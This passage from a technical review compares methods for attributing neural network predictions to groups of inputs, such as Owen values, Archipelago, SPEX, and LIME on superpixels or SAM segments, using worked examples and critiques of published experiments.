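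The proof has the same weakness as the interval for refitting. If a group adds nothing, shuffling its residuals doesn't change the ideal model's predictions, so the average and the standard deviation both shrink to zero. The proof's approximation doesn't establish how their ratio behaves in that case, so the simulations are the more important evidence.

In the main simulation, 50 inputs formed ten blocks of five, with correlations of 0.8 inside each block and between 0 and 0.8 across blocks. One input from each of five blocks affected the outcome. Over 100 runs of 1,000 cases, the conditional test with a neural network kept the type-I error rate at the 5% target for every correlation. Ordinary permutation with the same network ranked the blocks about as well but produced too many false positives when the blocks were strongly correlated. The conditional test with a random forest also exceeded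 the target at high correlations. The forest was less accurate, with an R² of about 0.8 compared with 0.95 for the network.

In this design, grouping helps when the blocks are uncorrelated with each other. An influential input then keeps only 25% of its variance once the other four inputs in its block are known, but keeps all of it when the whole block varies together. If the correlation across blocks is also 0.8, the input keeps about 20% of its variance whether it varies alone or with its block, because inputs in other blocks predict it as well as those in its own block do.

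Chamma and colleagues then predicted the age of 8,357 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, from 16 predefined groups. These ranged from a single demographic variable to 1,485 measures of connectivity between brain regions. Their network first compressed each group into a short learned summary, which roughly halved computing time in a simulation with large groups. Lifestyle and education were significant at p < 0.001 even given the brain data, and so were all the brain groups except mean diffusivity, the average rate at which water diffuses through tissue. Removing the non-significant groups did not visibly worsen the model's predictions, which still had an R² of 0.8 and a mean error of 2.9 years.

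Mean diffusivity, the exception, is by definition the average of the diffusion rates along three perpendicular directions. Each of those rates formed its own group, so the conditional importance of mean diffusivity should be zero. But mean diffusivity and any two of the rates determine the third, so the three rates should have scored zero as well, and the test found them highly important. A likely explanation is that the test conditioned on the compressed summaries, which don't preserve the exact relationship. An imperfect random forest could have the same effect. Either way, the p-values depend on how well the method reconstructs one group from the others.

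### Adding up contributions in an additive model

Models that are sums of separate functions allow a much cheaper calculation. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, use explainable boosting machines, additive models that learn a curve fᵢ for each input with boosted trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs. They define the importance of a group as

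I_G = average over the training cases of | Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) |

where the sum runs over the inputs in G. Each curve averages zero. The absolute value comes after the sum, so contributions of +0.5 and −0.5 in the same case cancel, unlike in the total that Caraker and colleagues recommend for correlated groups. A group's importance can't exceed the sum of its members' importances. Groups can overlap, and nobody has to choose them before training.

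In simulations with two inputs, the group could score more or less than either input alone. When one input was an exact copy of the other, the model split the signal evenly between them and the group scored twice as much as either. When the outcome was whether x exceeded z, the two inputs had opposite effects on the prediction. The group then scored slightly more than either input if they were independent, but less than either if they were strongly correlated, because their contributions nearly cancelled in most cases.

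Bosschieter and colleagues applied the measure to a model that predicts depressive symptoms from 154 inputs in nine groups, using data from 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents. Five groups scored higher than the best single input. The top group covered life events and trauma, although only five of its inputs were among the 20 most important. A model trained on the top three groups was almost as accurate as one trained on all nine. Grouped permutation gave the same top two groups but ranked a set of neuropsychological tests fifth instead of third. Bosschieter and colleagues favour their own ranking because the literature links such tests to depression, but that literature doesn't address how this model predicts symptoms.

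A second study predicted death within 90 days of a hip replacement for 105,336 patients. A group of neighbourhood characteristics, such as income, education and internet access, scored about eight times as much as race, and more than age and sex combined. This comparison favours the group, partly because explainable boosting machines divide the signal shared by correlated inputs evenly among them. If race and several neighbourhood variables carry the same information, most of the credit goes to the neighbourhood variables. A group's score also grows with its size, roughly as √k for k independent contributions of similar strength, so a group of 12 would score about 3.5 times as much as one of its members. The definition of group importance leaves out the terms for pairs of inputs, so it would give a group no credit for an interaction between its own members.

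*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another score that is quick to compute. It measures how consistently a group's inputs rise and fall with the model's output. The paper presents two formulas for the score as equivalent, but they agree only if all the group's inputs move in the same direction in each case. If one input contributes 3 and another −1 in a single case, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0.75.

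### Group RATE for Bayesian neural networks

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, 2020) scores groups using the uncertainty in a model's weights. Its method, RATE (short for "relative centrality"), needs a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over weights instead of a single value for each. In the paper's version, only the last layer's weights are uncertain.

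The method first summarises each input by an effect size analogue, which plays the role of a regression coefficient:

β̃ⱼ = cov(xⱼ, f)

An input's effect size is the covariance, across the dataset, between that input and the network's output before any conversion to a probability. An earlier version regressed the outputs on all the inputs at once, which is unstable when pixels nearly determine one another. Each draw of the network's weights gives different outputs and therefore different covariances. Across draws, the covariances jointly follow a normal distribution. Covariance captures only linear trends, so the effect size is zero if the output is x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero.

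The second step measures how much the distribution of the other inputs' effects would change if the group's effects were known to be zero:

KLD_G = KL( p(β̃_−G) ‖ p(β̃_−G | β̃_G = 0) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Dividing each group's divergence by the sum over all groups gives shares that add up to 1.

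The score depends on how the group's effects correlate with those of other inputs, so a group with a large effect can still score low. Suppose two inputs have uncertain effects, each with a variance of 1, and the first has a mean effect of 2. If the correlation between the two effects is 0.5, the divergence for the first input is about 0.69. If the correlation is zero, learning that the first effect is zero changes nothing about the second, so the divergence is 0 however large the first effect is. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues write that RATE would still identify an important input with no such correlations, but their formula gives it a score of zero. Putting all the inputs with correlated effects into one group would usually make an explanation clearer, but here it can leave the group without the outside correlations that produce its score.

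Their test of group RATE used genetic data from about 2,000 mice, with roughly 10,000 genetic markers sorted into 3,749 genes. The method selected 49 genes for body mass index and 44 for HDL cholesterol, more than either of two alternatives, and the selected genes overlapped with gene sets already linked to those traits. But a gene counted as significant if its share exceeded 1/3,749, the average share. Whenever shares are unequal, some genes must exceed the average, so the number selected is not evidence of accuracy.

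In their image experiment, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues scored single pixels rather than groups. They trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 12,665 images cropped to 324 pixels. RATE highlighted the centre, where the stroke of a one falls, and a ring in the shape of a zero. When they shuffled the pixels across test images, starting with the highest-ranked, accuracy fell faster with rankings based on averaged gradients than with RATE's ranking. On the harder task of separating odd from even digits, RATE was among the three best methods.

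Two things limit the method's use on images. First, computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs. The researchers found it hard to go beyond about 10,000 inputs, whereas a high-quality medical image can have a million pixels. They suggest a faster way to update the calculation from one input to the next. Grouping the pixels doesn't avoid the problem, because the formula for groups still uses the covariances between all the individual effects. For a million pixels, the covariance matrix has 10¹² entries and would take up about eight terabytes. Second, each input must have the same meaning in every case, which is true of aligned medical scans but not of ordinary photographs.

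## How is credit divided when groups act together?

One can score a group for a single prediction by adding up its members' separate scores or by treating the group as one unit. The two scores often differ. The function f = x₁x₂x₃, evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, shows why.

### Adding up members or scoring the group

As noted in the first section, each input in this example has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the values of x₁ and x₂ add up to 2/3. If x₁ and x₂ always enter together, there are only two players, {1, 2} and {3}. Whichever enters last gets all the credit, and each comes last in half the orders, so each gets 1/2.

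The gap can be much larger for images. If the output is the product of 1,000 pixels in a dog's ear and one pixel elsewhere, the ear gets 1,000/1,001 of the credit when we add up its pixels' scores, but only 1/2 when we treat it as a single player.

Grouping can also raise a group's credit. Suppose a model returns 1 if at least two of three inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, so x₁ and x₂ again add up to 2/3. If we treat {1, 2} as a single player, the model returns 1 whenever that player is present, with or without x₃, so the pair gets a credit of 1 and x₃ gets 0.

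If each input is either present or absent, we can write any model as a weighted sum of products of inputs. Consider a product of k members of the group and m inputs outside it, which remain separate players. The members' scores add up to k/(k + m) of the product's weight, while the group, treated as a single player, gets 1/(1 + m). These fractions are equal if k = 1 or m = 0. The group's score can therefore differ from the sum of its members' scores only if some product contains at least two members and at least one outside input.

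Adding up members' scores is practical because one set of scores works for any grouping, even one with overlapping groups. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, used this to explain neural networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from gene activity. They added up the scores of the genes in each biological pathway, then rescaled the totals because some genes belong to several pathways, with a residual for genes that belong to none. The highest-scoring pathways included several that earlier studies had linked to these diseases. That would be stronger evidence for the method if low-scoring pathways had fewer such links.

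Treating groups as players takes less computation when there are few groups. An exact calculation takes 2⁹ = 512 runs of the classifier for the nine cells of the dog photograph, and about a million for 20 superpixels.

### The Owen value

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, scores each group as a player and also divides its score among its members. It is an input's average credit over all orders in which the members of each group enter one directly after another. For the groups {1, 2} and {3}, there are four such orders:

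- x₁, x₂, x₃: x₃ gets the credit.
- x₂, x₁, x₃: x₃ gets the credit.
- x₃, x₁, x₂: x₂ gets the credit.
- x₃, x₂, x₁: x₁ gets the credit.

The two remaining orders don't count because x₃ would enter between x₁ and x₂. The Owen values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The values of x₁ and x₂ add up to 1/2, which is the group's Shapley value when it is treated as a single player. In any model, the Owen values of a group's members add up to the group's Shapley value.

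For the general formula, let there be m groups, and let input i belong to a group with t members. Then

Ωᵢ = Σ Σ 1/( m·C(m − 1, |H|) ) × 1/( t·C(t − 1, |S|) ) × ( v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) )

Here H is a set of other groups, Q is the set of all their inputs, and S is a set of other members of i's own group. The sums run over every H and every S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The two fractions are ordinary Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order of the members. Other groups are either completely present or absent, which removes most of the combinations that the Shapley value requires.

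The result depends on the grouping. If we paired x₂ with x₃ instead, x₁ would get 1/2 rather than 1/4, although the model treats all three inputs alike.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that the Owen value suits images better than the Shapley value because pixels work together in regions. They claim that it is the only score that satisfies a set of rules adapted to groups. One of these rules gives zero to every member of a group that never changes the output, but the Owen value breaks it. For the function x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 1), the group {1, 2} has no effect, yet the Owen values are 1 and −1. These scores are more informative than two zeros because they show that two effects cancel.

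### Hierarchies of image regions

Images need more than one level of grouping, because a group of 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to test. Hierarchical methods therefore divide the image into regions, those regions into smaller regions, and so on.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give a simple formula for the case in which every region splits into two. Let Q be the set of pixels already present, and let region T split into T₁, which contains pixel i, and T₂, which doesn't. Then

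Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

The formula averages two cases, one with the neighbouring region T₂ present and one with it absent. It then does the same one level down. For each of the smallest regions, it takes the change the region makes to the output and divides it equally among the region's pixels. In the three-input example, x₁ has four contexts, because x₂ and x₃ can each be present or absent. Adding x₁ changes the output by 1 in one of them, so its credit is 1/4, as before.

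After d levels of splitting there are 2^d regions, each with 2^d contexts, so the number of model calls grows as 4^d. Splitting an image of 10,000 pixels all the way down would take about 100 million calls. In practice, the software is limited to a fixed number of calls, such as 100 to 1,000. It starts with the whole image and keeps splitting the region with the largest total score, using two calls per split. This search can miss a region in which some parts raise the output and others lower it by the same amount, because the region's total is zero.

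According to Rashid and colleagues, the partition explainer in the widely used SHAP software and h-Shap both cut the image into rectangles regardless of what it shows. ShapBPT and O-Shap instead use regions that follow the image's colours or edges. The next section explains how to find such regions.

Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with the partition explainer and other methods in seven experiments, including one with ResNet-50 on 574 photographs. On average, ShapBPT did better on insertion and deletion tests, and its highest-scored pixels overlapped more with outlines of the object. With 100 calls, it already outperformed most of the other methods.

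The overlap results are hard to interpret for a real network, which may rely on the background. One experiment avoids this problem by using an artificial model whose output is the share of the object's pixels that remain visible, so the correct explanation is known. But the pixels don't interact in this model, so the hierarchy affects only how quickly the search finds the object's outline, not how credit is divided. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ShapBPT is efficient, but it doesn't test whether its groups divide joint effects well.

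### Interaction as a second difference

The methods above divide a joint effect among inputs or groups. An interaction term instead measures the part of the effect that isn't the sum of the separate effects. For inputs i and j, with actual values x and baseline values x′, it is the mixed second difference

δᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ, xⱼ, c) − f(x′ᵢ, xⱼ, c) − f(xᵢ, x′ⱼ, c) + f(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ, c)

where c contains the values of all other inputs, called the context. The formula also works for two groups, if each group switches as a whole between its actual and baseline values. PredDiff's interaction measure is built from the same four terms with the opposite sign, using random replacements instead of a fixed baseline.

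In the three-input example, δ₁₂ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if x₃ is present. If x₃ is at its baseline, all four outputs are 0, so δ₁₂ is 0 too. An interaction term is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the values of the other inputs.

The sign of the interaction term δ can also be misleading. Suppose a sentiment model scores a film review −1 if it contains "bad", "awful" or both, and 0 otherwise. For the two words together, δ = −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1. The interaction is positive because the words are redundant, even though together they lower the score by 1. Tsang and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an interaction term shouldn't serve as a group's attribution.

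### Archipelago

Their method, Archipelago, uses interaction terms only to find groups and then scores each group separately. For images, the inputs are superpixels and the baseline is black. The method has three steps:

1. For each pair of inputs, compute δ once with all other inputs at their actual values and once with all of them at the baseline. The strength of the interaction is the average of the two squared values.
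2. Keep the strongest pairs and merge those that overlap, so that {1, 2} and {2, 3} become {1, 2, 3}. Inputs that belong to no pair remain single.
3. Score each group by putting it into the baseline: φ(G) = f(x_G, x′ elsewhere) − f(x′).

The two contexts detect different interactions. Pairs of inputs in x₁x₂x₃ interact only when the third input is present, while pairs in the maximum of three inputs interact only when the third is absent, because a present third input produces the output by itself. Neither context detects the interaction between x₁ and x₂ in x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄) at (1, 1, 1, 1), which appears only if x₃ is present and x₄ is absent. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixtures of actual and baseline values don't create interactions among more than three inputs.

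For f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, every pair has a strength of 1/2, so Archipelago merges all three inputs into one group with a score of 1. If the user kept only the pair {1, 2}, its score would be f(1, 1, 0) − f(0, 0, 0) = 0. Input 3 would also score 0, and the explanation would account for none of the output. But removing {1, 2} from the actual input lowers the output by f(1, 1, 1) − f(0, 0, 1) = 1. The pair's score depends on whether x₃ is present or at its baseline, so an explanation has to include the context used.

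Tsang and colleagues prove that the group scores add up to the difference being explained, but the proof requires merging all interactions. In a deep network, almost every pair might interact slightly, and 49 pairs are enough to join 50 superpixels into one group. Their image examples therefore use only the five strongest pairs, so the guarantee no longer applies. Merging also hides structure, as in the earlier example x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, where it replaces two overlapping groups with a single group of three.

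For p inputs, the first step takes p² + p + 2 model calls, since many calls are used for several pairs. For 50 superpixels, that is 2,552 calls, plus at most one for each group.

Tsang and colleagues tested the scores by comparing them with human labels. For text, they used BERT, a language model trained to classify film reviews, and measured the correlation between its attributions and people's ratings of individual words and phrases. For images, they used the network ResNet-152 and checked whether segments showing the predicted object scored higher than other segments. The last column gives the probability that a random segment showing the object scores higher than a random segment that doesn't. All figures cover only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores.

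| Method | Words | Phrases | Image segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archipelago's group score | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Removal from the actual input | 0.333 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.473 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Shapley Taylor interaction index | 0.657 | 0.286 | 0.626 |

The best competing method for phrases, designed specifically for text, reached 0.794. It isn't surprising that the Shapley Taylor index scored low on phrases, because the index measures interaction and the labels describe total sentiment. The index was also too slow for larger groups, so it was run only on pairs.

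The most informative comparison is between the first two rows, which differ only in context. The gap is probably due to redundancy. If several parts of a dog are each enough for the classifier, adding one to a black image raises the score a lot, while removing one from the full photograph changes it little. But agreement with human labels doesn't prove that a score describes the network correctly. One segment on a black background is also very different from the network's training images, which raises the problem of missingness bias again.

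The detection step performed perfectly in simulations with 40 inputs. Most alternatives did little better than chance on three of the four test functions. Those three functions contained the kinds of interaction that the two contexts are meant to detect, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the step detects other kinds.

### Agglomerative contextual decomposition

*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) scores a region of an image by following its contribution through the network, without removing anything from the image. At every layer, the method divides each value into β, the part credited to the region, and γ, the part credited to everything else. The two parts add up to the actual value, and the final β is the region's score.

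Each type of layer has its own rule. In a layer that computes weighted sums, the weights W apply to β and γ separately, and the bias, a constant term, is divided in proportion to the sizes of Wβ and Wγ. A ReLU layer replaces negative values with zero. Its new β is ReLU(β), and its new γ is the rest of the output, ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β). Max-pooling, which selects the largest of several values, keeps β and γ from the position where the full image's value, β + γ, is largest.

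For inputs of 0 and 1, a network with a single unit can compute the three-input example as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). At (1, 1, 1), the group {1, 2} contributes 2 to the sum and x₃ contributes 1. Dividing the bias of −2 in the same proportion gives −4/3 to the group and −2/3 to x₃, so β = 2/3 and γ = 1/3. The group's score, β, equals the sum of its members' Shapley values.

A two-layer network can compute h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and then ReLU(h + x₃ − 1). It gives the same output as the other network for all inputs between 0 and 1, but {1, 2} now scores 1/2 because h and x₃ each contribute 1 and split the last bias equally. The single inputs score 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which happen to be the Owen values. The scores thus reflect how a network combines its inputs. Some users may want this, but it conflicts with the principle from the first section that networks with equal outputs should get equal attributions.

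The rules also came partly from trial and error. An earlier version worked poorly on deep image networks, so Singh and colleagues changed how it treated biases and ReLU steps.

The second half of the method builds a hierarchy of regions:

1. Score every starting unit, such as a superpixel.
2. Select the highest-scoring unit and any others close to it, and add them to the hierarchy.
3. Extend each selected region by one adjacent unit in every possible way, and rank each extension by how much it raises the region's score.
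4. Select the best extensions and repeat. For images, stop after a set number of rounds and merge the remaining regions one by one.

Singh and colleagues call the increase in step 3 an interaction score, but it also includes the new unit's own contribution. In an additive model, the increase would equal the new unit's own score, so units with high scores would join a region even without interacting with it.

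Scoring one region takes about as long as one run of the network. The hierarchy requires many scores, so for photographs Singh and colleagues started from 14-by-14 superpixels instead of single pixels. In one example, a network classified a photograph of a hockey player as "puck". The hierarchy showed that both the puck and the player's skates contributed to this prediction, which suggests that the network had learned to associate skates with pucks. A later section covers their study of whether such hierarchies help people.

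### Finding a few interactions among many inputs

Testing every possible group quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. With 100 inputs, there are about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing interaction methods, including the shapiq software, handle only about 20 inputs. The paper's method handles about 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter.

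SPEX writes the model's output as a sum over sets of inputs:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

Here S is the set of inputs that are present. Each coefficient F(T) is added if an even number of T's members are present and subtracted if an odd number are. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that can be on or off. The function x₁x₂x₃ has eight coefficients, one for each subset of its inputs, and each is 1/8 or −1/8.

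Shapley values can be computed from the coefficients without further model calls. The value for input i is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all sets T of odd size that contain i. In the example, that is −2 × (−1/8 − 1/24) = 1/3, as expected.

If only a few coefficients are large, SPEX can find them without testing every set of inputs. It chooses which inputs to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. The pattern of changes in the output then shows which inputs belong to each large coefficient. With the paper's settings, this takes roughly 3,840 × log₂ n model calls for n inputs, or about 38,000 for 1,000 inputs.

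*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls with a second assumption, that a large interaction among inputs usually comes with large interactions among subsets of those inputs. The method masks random sets of inputs, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. In the paper's experiments, this took between 2n·log₂ n and 8n·log₂ n model calls.

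Both papers measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random inputs are masked. On long texts, SPEX predicted the output up to about 20% better than methods that score single inputs. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. One of its tests used 50 captioned photographs and CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Each photograph's 48 patches and the words of its caption made 60 to 85 inputs in total. About 200 coefficients were enough to approximate CLIP's output well.

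Kang and colleagues asked a vision-language model what a single photograph showed, and its answer was that a dog was playing with a basketball. Using SPEX, they found positive interactions between patches of the dog and patches of the ball, and negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which suggests that those parts were redundant.

The table gives approximate numbers of model calls for 50 image regions.

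| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 10¹⁵ |
| Hierarchical Owen values with a fixed budget | 100 to 1,000 |
| Archipelago | 2,550 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 50 to start, then one per candidate region |
| SPEX | 22,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 560 to 2,300 |

The assumption behind ProxySPEX held in the tasks Butler and colleagues examined. At least 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one input from a large interaction were also among the largest interactions. This is partly a property of the Fourier transform, in which the product x₁x₂x₃, a single interaction among three inputs, has equally large coefficients for every subset. In a simulation with ten random groups of five inputs and no related subsets, the boosted trees performed poorly.

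An explanation can also be accurate on random masks but miss interactions among many inputs. A product of 20 patches has about a million coefficients, each around a millionth in size. Only about one random mask in a million keeps all 20 patches, so an explanation that omits the product could still predict almost every masked output correctly, but it would miss the reason for the prediction on the full image. The total insertion error, discussed earlier, has the same weakness.

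### Totals, member scores or interaction terms?

A group total is best for questions about a whole region. If the totals have to add up to the model's output, the regions should be the players in a Shapley calculation. If the question is about only one region, a direct comparison is simpler. A doctor could remove a suspected tumour from a scan to see whether the prediction depends on it, or insert it into a blank image to see whether it is enough by itself to produce the prediction. These two tests can give opposite answers, as they do for the product x₁x₂x₃.

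Member scores are more useful when the groups overlap or nobody has chosen them yet, as with genes and pathways. They also show which part of a region matters most. The Owen value is better when the scores within a region should add up to that region's score, provided the user can justify the grouping.

Interaction terms show whether parts work together or duplicate each other. They don't measure how much the parts contribute, since two inputs in an additive model can account for the whole output and still have an interaction of zero. Computing interactions only for regions that have a large effect when removed individually would save time but miss redundant regions, such as a dog's two ears if either one were enough for the classifier.

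## Where do the groups come from?

Grouping the pixels of an image requires boundaries, and these usually come from one of five sources.

| Source | What sets the boundaries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patches | A grid, the same for every image | It cuts through objects |
| Superpixels | Similar colour and nearby position | One region can mix objects, or one object can fall into many regions |
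| Segmentation models | A network trained to outline objects and their parts | The classifier may not use those objects as units |
| Groups learned with the model | Training for accurate predictions | The groups may mean nothing to people |
| Groups named by experts | Knowledge of the subject | Drawing them for every image takes a lot of work |

### Superpixels

Superpixel algorithms adapt the regions to the image. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, by Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), describes several. One of the most common, SLIC, starts with k centres on a regular grid. It assigns each pixel to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats both steps. The distance between a pixel and a centre is

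D = √( d_c² + m²·(d_s/S)² )

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in the image and S is the initial spacing of the centres. With 10,000 pixels and 100 superpixels, S is 10. A large m produces compact regions, while a small m lets them follow the edges between colours. Quickshift, the default in LIME, links each pixel to a point of higher density in a space that combines colour and position. It gives the user no direct control over the number or size of the regions.

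### LIME on superpixels

LIME, which an earlier section introduced briefly, scores superpixels in five steps:

1. Segment the image into d superpixels.
2. Draw a random list z of d zeros and ones. Paint over each superpixel that has a zero, for example in grey or black.
3. Run the classifier on the result and record the probability of the chosen class, f(z).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times, and give each sample a weight π(z) that is larger the closer it is to the original image.
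5. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d·z_d that minimises the sum of π(z)·(g(z) − f(z))². The coefficient wᵢ is the score of superpixel i.

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) gives the weight as π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the Euclidean distance between z and a list of ones. D² is the number of superpixels switched off, so each superpixel switched off shrinks the weight by the same factor.

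Suppose a classifier returns 1 if either of a dog's ears is visible and 0 otherwise, and each ear is one superpixel. With σ = 1, the full image has a weight of 1, an image without one ear has 0.37, and an image without both has 0.14. The best linear fit gives each ear a score of 0.27. If the classifier returned 1 only when both ears were visible, each would score 0.73. But if the segmentation put both ears into one superpixel, that region would score 1 for either classifier, and the explanation couldn't distinguish the two classifiers.

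LIME is less local than its name, "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", suggests. If there are 100 superpixels and each is switched off with probability one half, nearly every sample is missing between 35 and 65 of them. The weights favour the samples closest to the original image, but even these are missing large parts of it. LIME therefore mostly describes how the classifier behaves on badly damaged images, where missingness bias is a problem.

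Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, show that as the number of samples grows, LIME's score for each superpixel converges to a value similar to the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. In a linear model, a large superpixel can therefore outscore a small one just because it contains more pixels.

### How much does the segmentation matter?

Schallner and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as relevant. The average overlap with Quickshift was 0.52 at its default settings and 0.89 after tuning. Tuned SLIC reached 0.96, and tuned compact watershed reached 0.98. They tuned each segmentation algorithm to maximise this overlap, so the results show what is possible when the marked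 area is already known. Like other comparisons with human labels, this one doesn't show which parts of the image the network used.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They removed pixels in order of their scores, in both directions, and measured how much higher the network's output stayed when the lowest-scoring pixels went first. The segmentation had a significant effect, while the formula that turns outputs into scores had little. With thousands of random masks, the formulas from LIME, SHAP, RISE and prediction difference analysis all scored between 24% and 26%.

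With only 50 random masks, however, the formula did matter. LIME and SHAP fell to 6.8%, while the other two scored 16%. This is probably because LIME and SHAP fit a regression with about 50 unknown coefficients for the 49 regions, so 50 samples barely determined it. The other two formulas only calculate averages.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They compared superpixels with a plain grid and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. The table shows how well the rankings from repeated runs agreed, how well the linear model fitted the classifier (R²), and the insertion test score (higher is better).

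| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Text boxes, rest of page in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the good results to regions that match the structure of a document. But the most consistent explanations came from a 16-cell grid that ignores the page's content, so the number of regions seems to matter at least as much for consistency. Fewer regions mean fewer coefficients to estimate from the same samples. High consistency is therefore a weak argument for a segmentation, since cutting each page into quarters would probably achieve it too.

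The insertion score for text boxes is also hard to interpret, because it fell from 0.76 to 0.18 when the rest of the page became one additional region. This may be because the background stayed visible throughout the test when only the text boxes were regions, which would have kept the images closer to real documents.

Many documents in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their type. Earlier studies found that classifiers use these codes as a shortcut and lose accuracy when the codes are hidden. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. They suggest that SLIC merged the small codes with the background around them. The comparison favours text boxes, because it covers only documents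 in which LIME with text boxes had ranked the code first. Even so, an auditor who used only SLIC could easily have missed a shortcut that other evidence confirms.

### Segmentation models

Knab and colleagues replace LIME's superpixels with segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects and their parts. SAM's segments can overlap, as those for a car and its door do, so the researchers discard segments smaller than 500 pixels and arrange the rest in a tree, with parts below the objects that contain them. They add pixels outside every segment to the nearest one. LIME first scores the whole objects, and the user can then split the highest-scoring ones into parts and run LIME again.

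In a photograph of a dog playing a guitar, SAM's segments matched the dog and the guitar more closely than superpixels did. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the classifier works. SAM does not use the classifier to segment the image, so its segments would be the same for a network that recognises guitars by their strings and one that recognises them by the hands holding them.

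Newer segmentation models also let users name the regions they want. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object. This makes it easy to test a specific suspicion, but someone has to have the suspicion first. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) warns that an explanation method based on SAM could be misapplied to medical images, using irrelevant concepts such as cats and trains.

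Another option is to build the classifier on the segments. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a network that encodes each SAM segment separately and combines the segments' contributions into a score for each class. The segments are then units of the model by design, but this approach can't explain an existing classifier.

### Sum-of-Parts

Sum-of-Parts, the system that You and colleagues propose to overcome the limits of single-input scores, learns its groups from the training labels, without any outlines of objects. For images, it has three components:

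1. The group generator scores every patch of the image several times, using separate attention heads. The top 20% of patches from each head form one group. Groups can overlap, and their patches don't have to touch.
2. The backbone is an ordinary pretrained classifier that stays frozen, so its weights don't change. It runs once for each group, with all other patches set to zero.
3. The group selector gives each group a weight, which is often exactly zero.

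The prediction is the weighted sum

f(x) = c₁·h(g₁ ⊙ x) + … + c_m·h(g_m ⊙ x)

where gᵢ is the mask for group i, gᵢ ⊙ x is the image with only that group visible, h is the backbone's score for the class and cᵢ is the group's weight.

The sparsemax function computes the weights by subtracting a threshold from each of the selector's scores and replacing negative results with zero. The threshold is the value that makes the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.8 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The more common softmax function would give 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, so every group would stay in the explanation. If the backbone's scores for the three groups are 4, 2 and −1, the prediction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2, and the groups contribute 2.4, 0.8 and 0.

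These contributions are exact because they are the terms of the calculation. But they explain the new system, not the backbone's prediction for the full image, and they don't show how the backbone got a score of 4 from the first group.

You et al. tested the system on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlines of the objects, using a vision transformer as the backbone. Its error rate was 0.267, compared with 0.097 for the backbone on full images. They also converted existing attribution methods into classifiers that see only the highest-scoring 20% of patches. The best of these used SHAP and had an error rate of 0.306.

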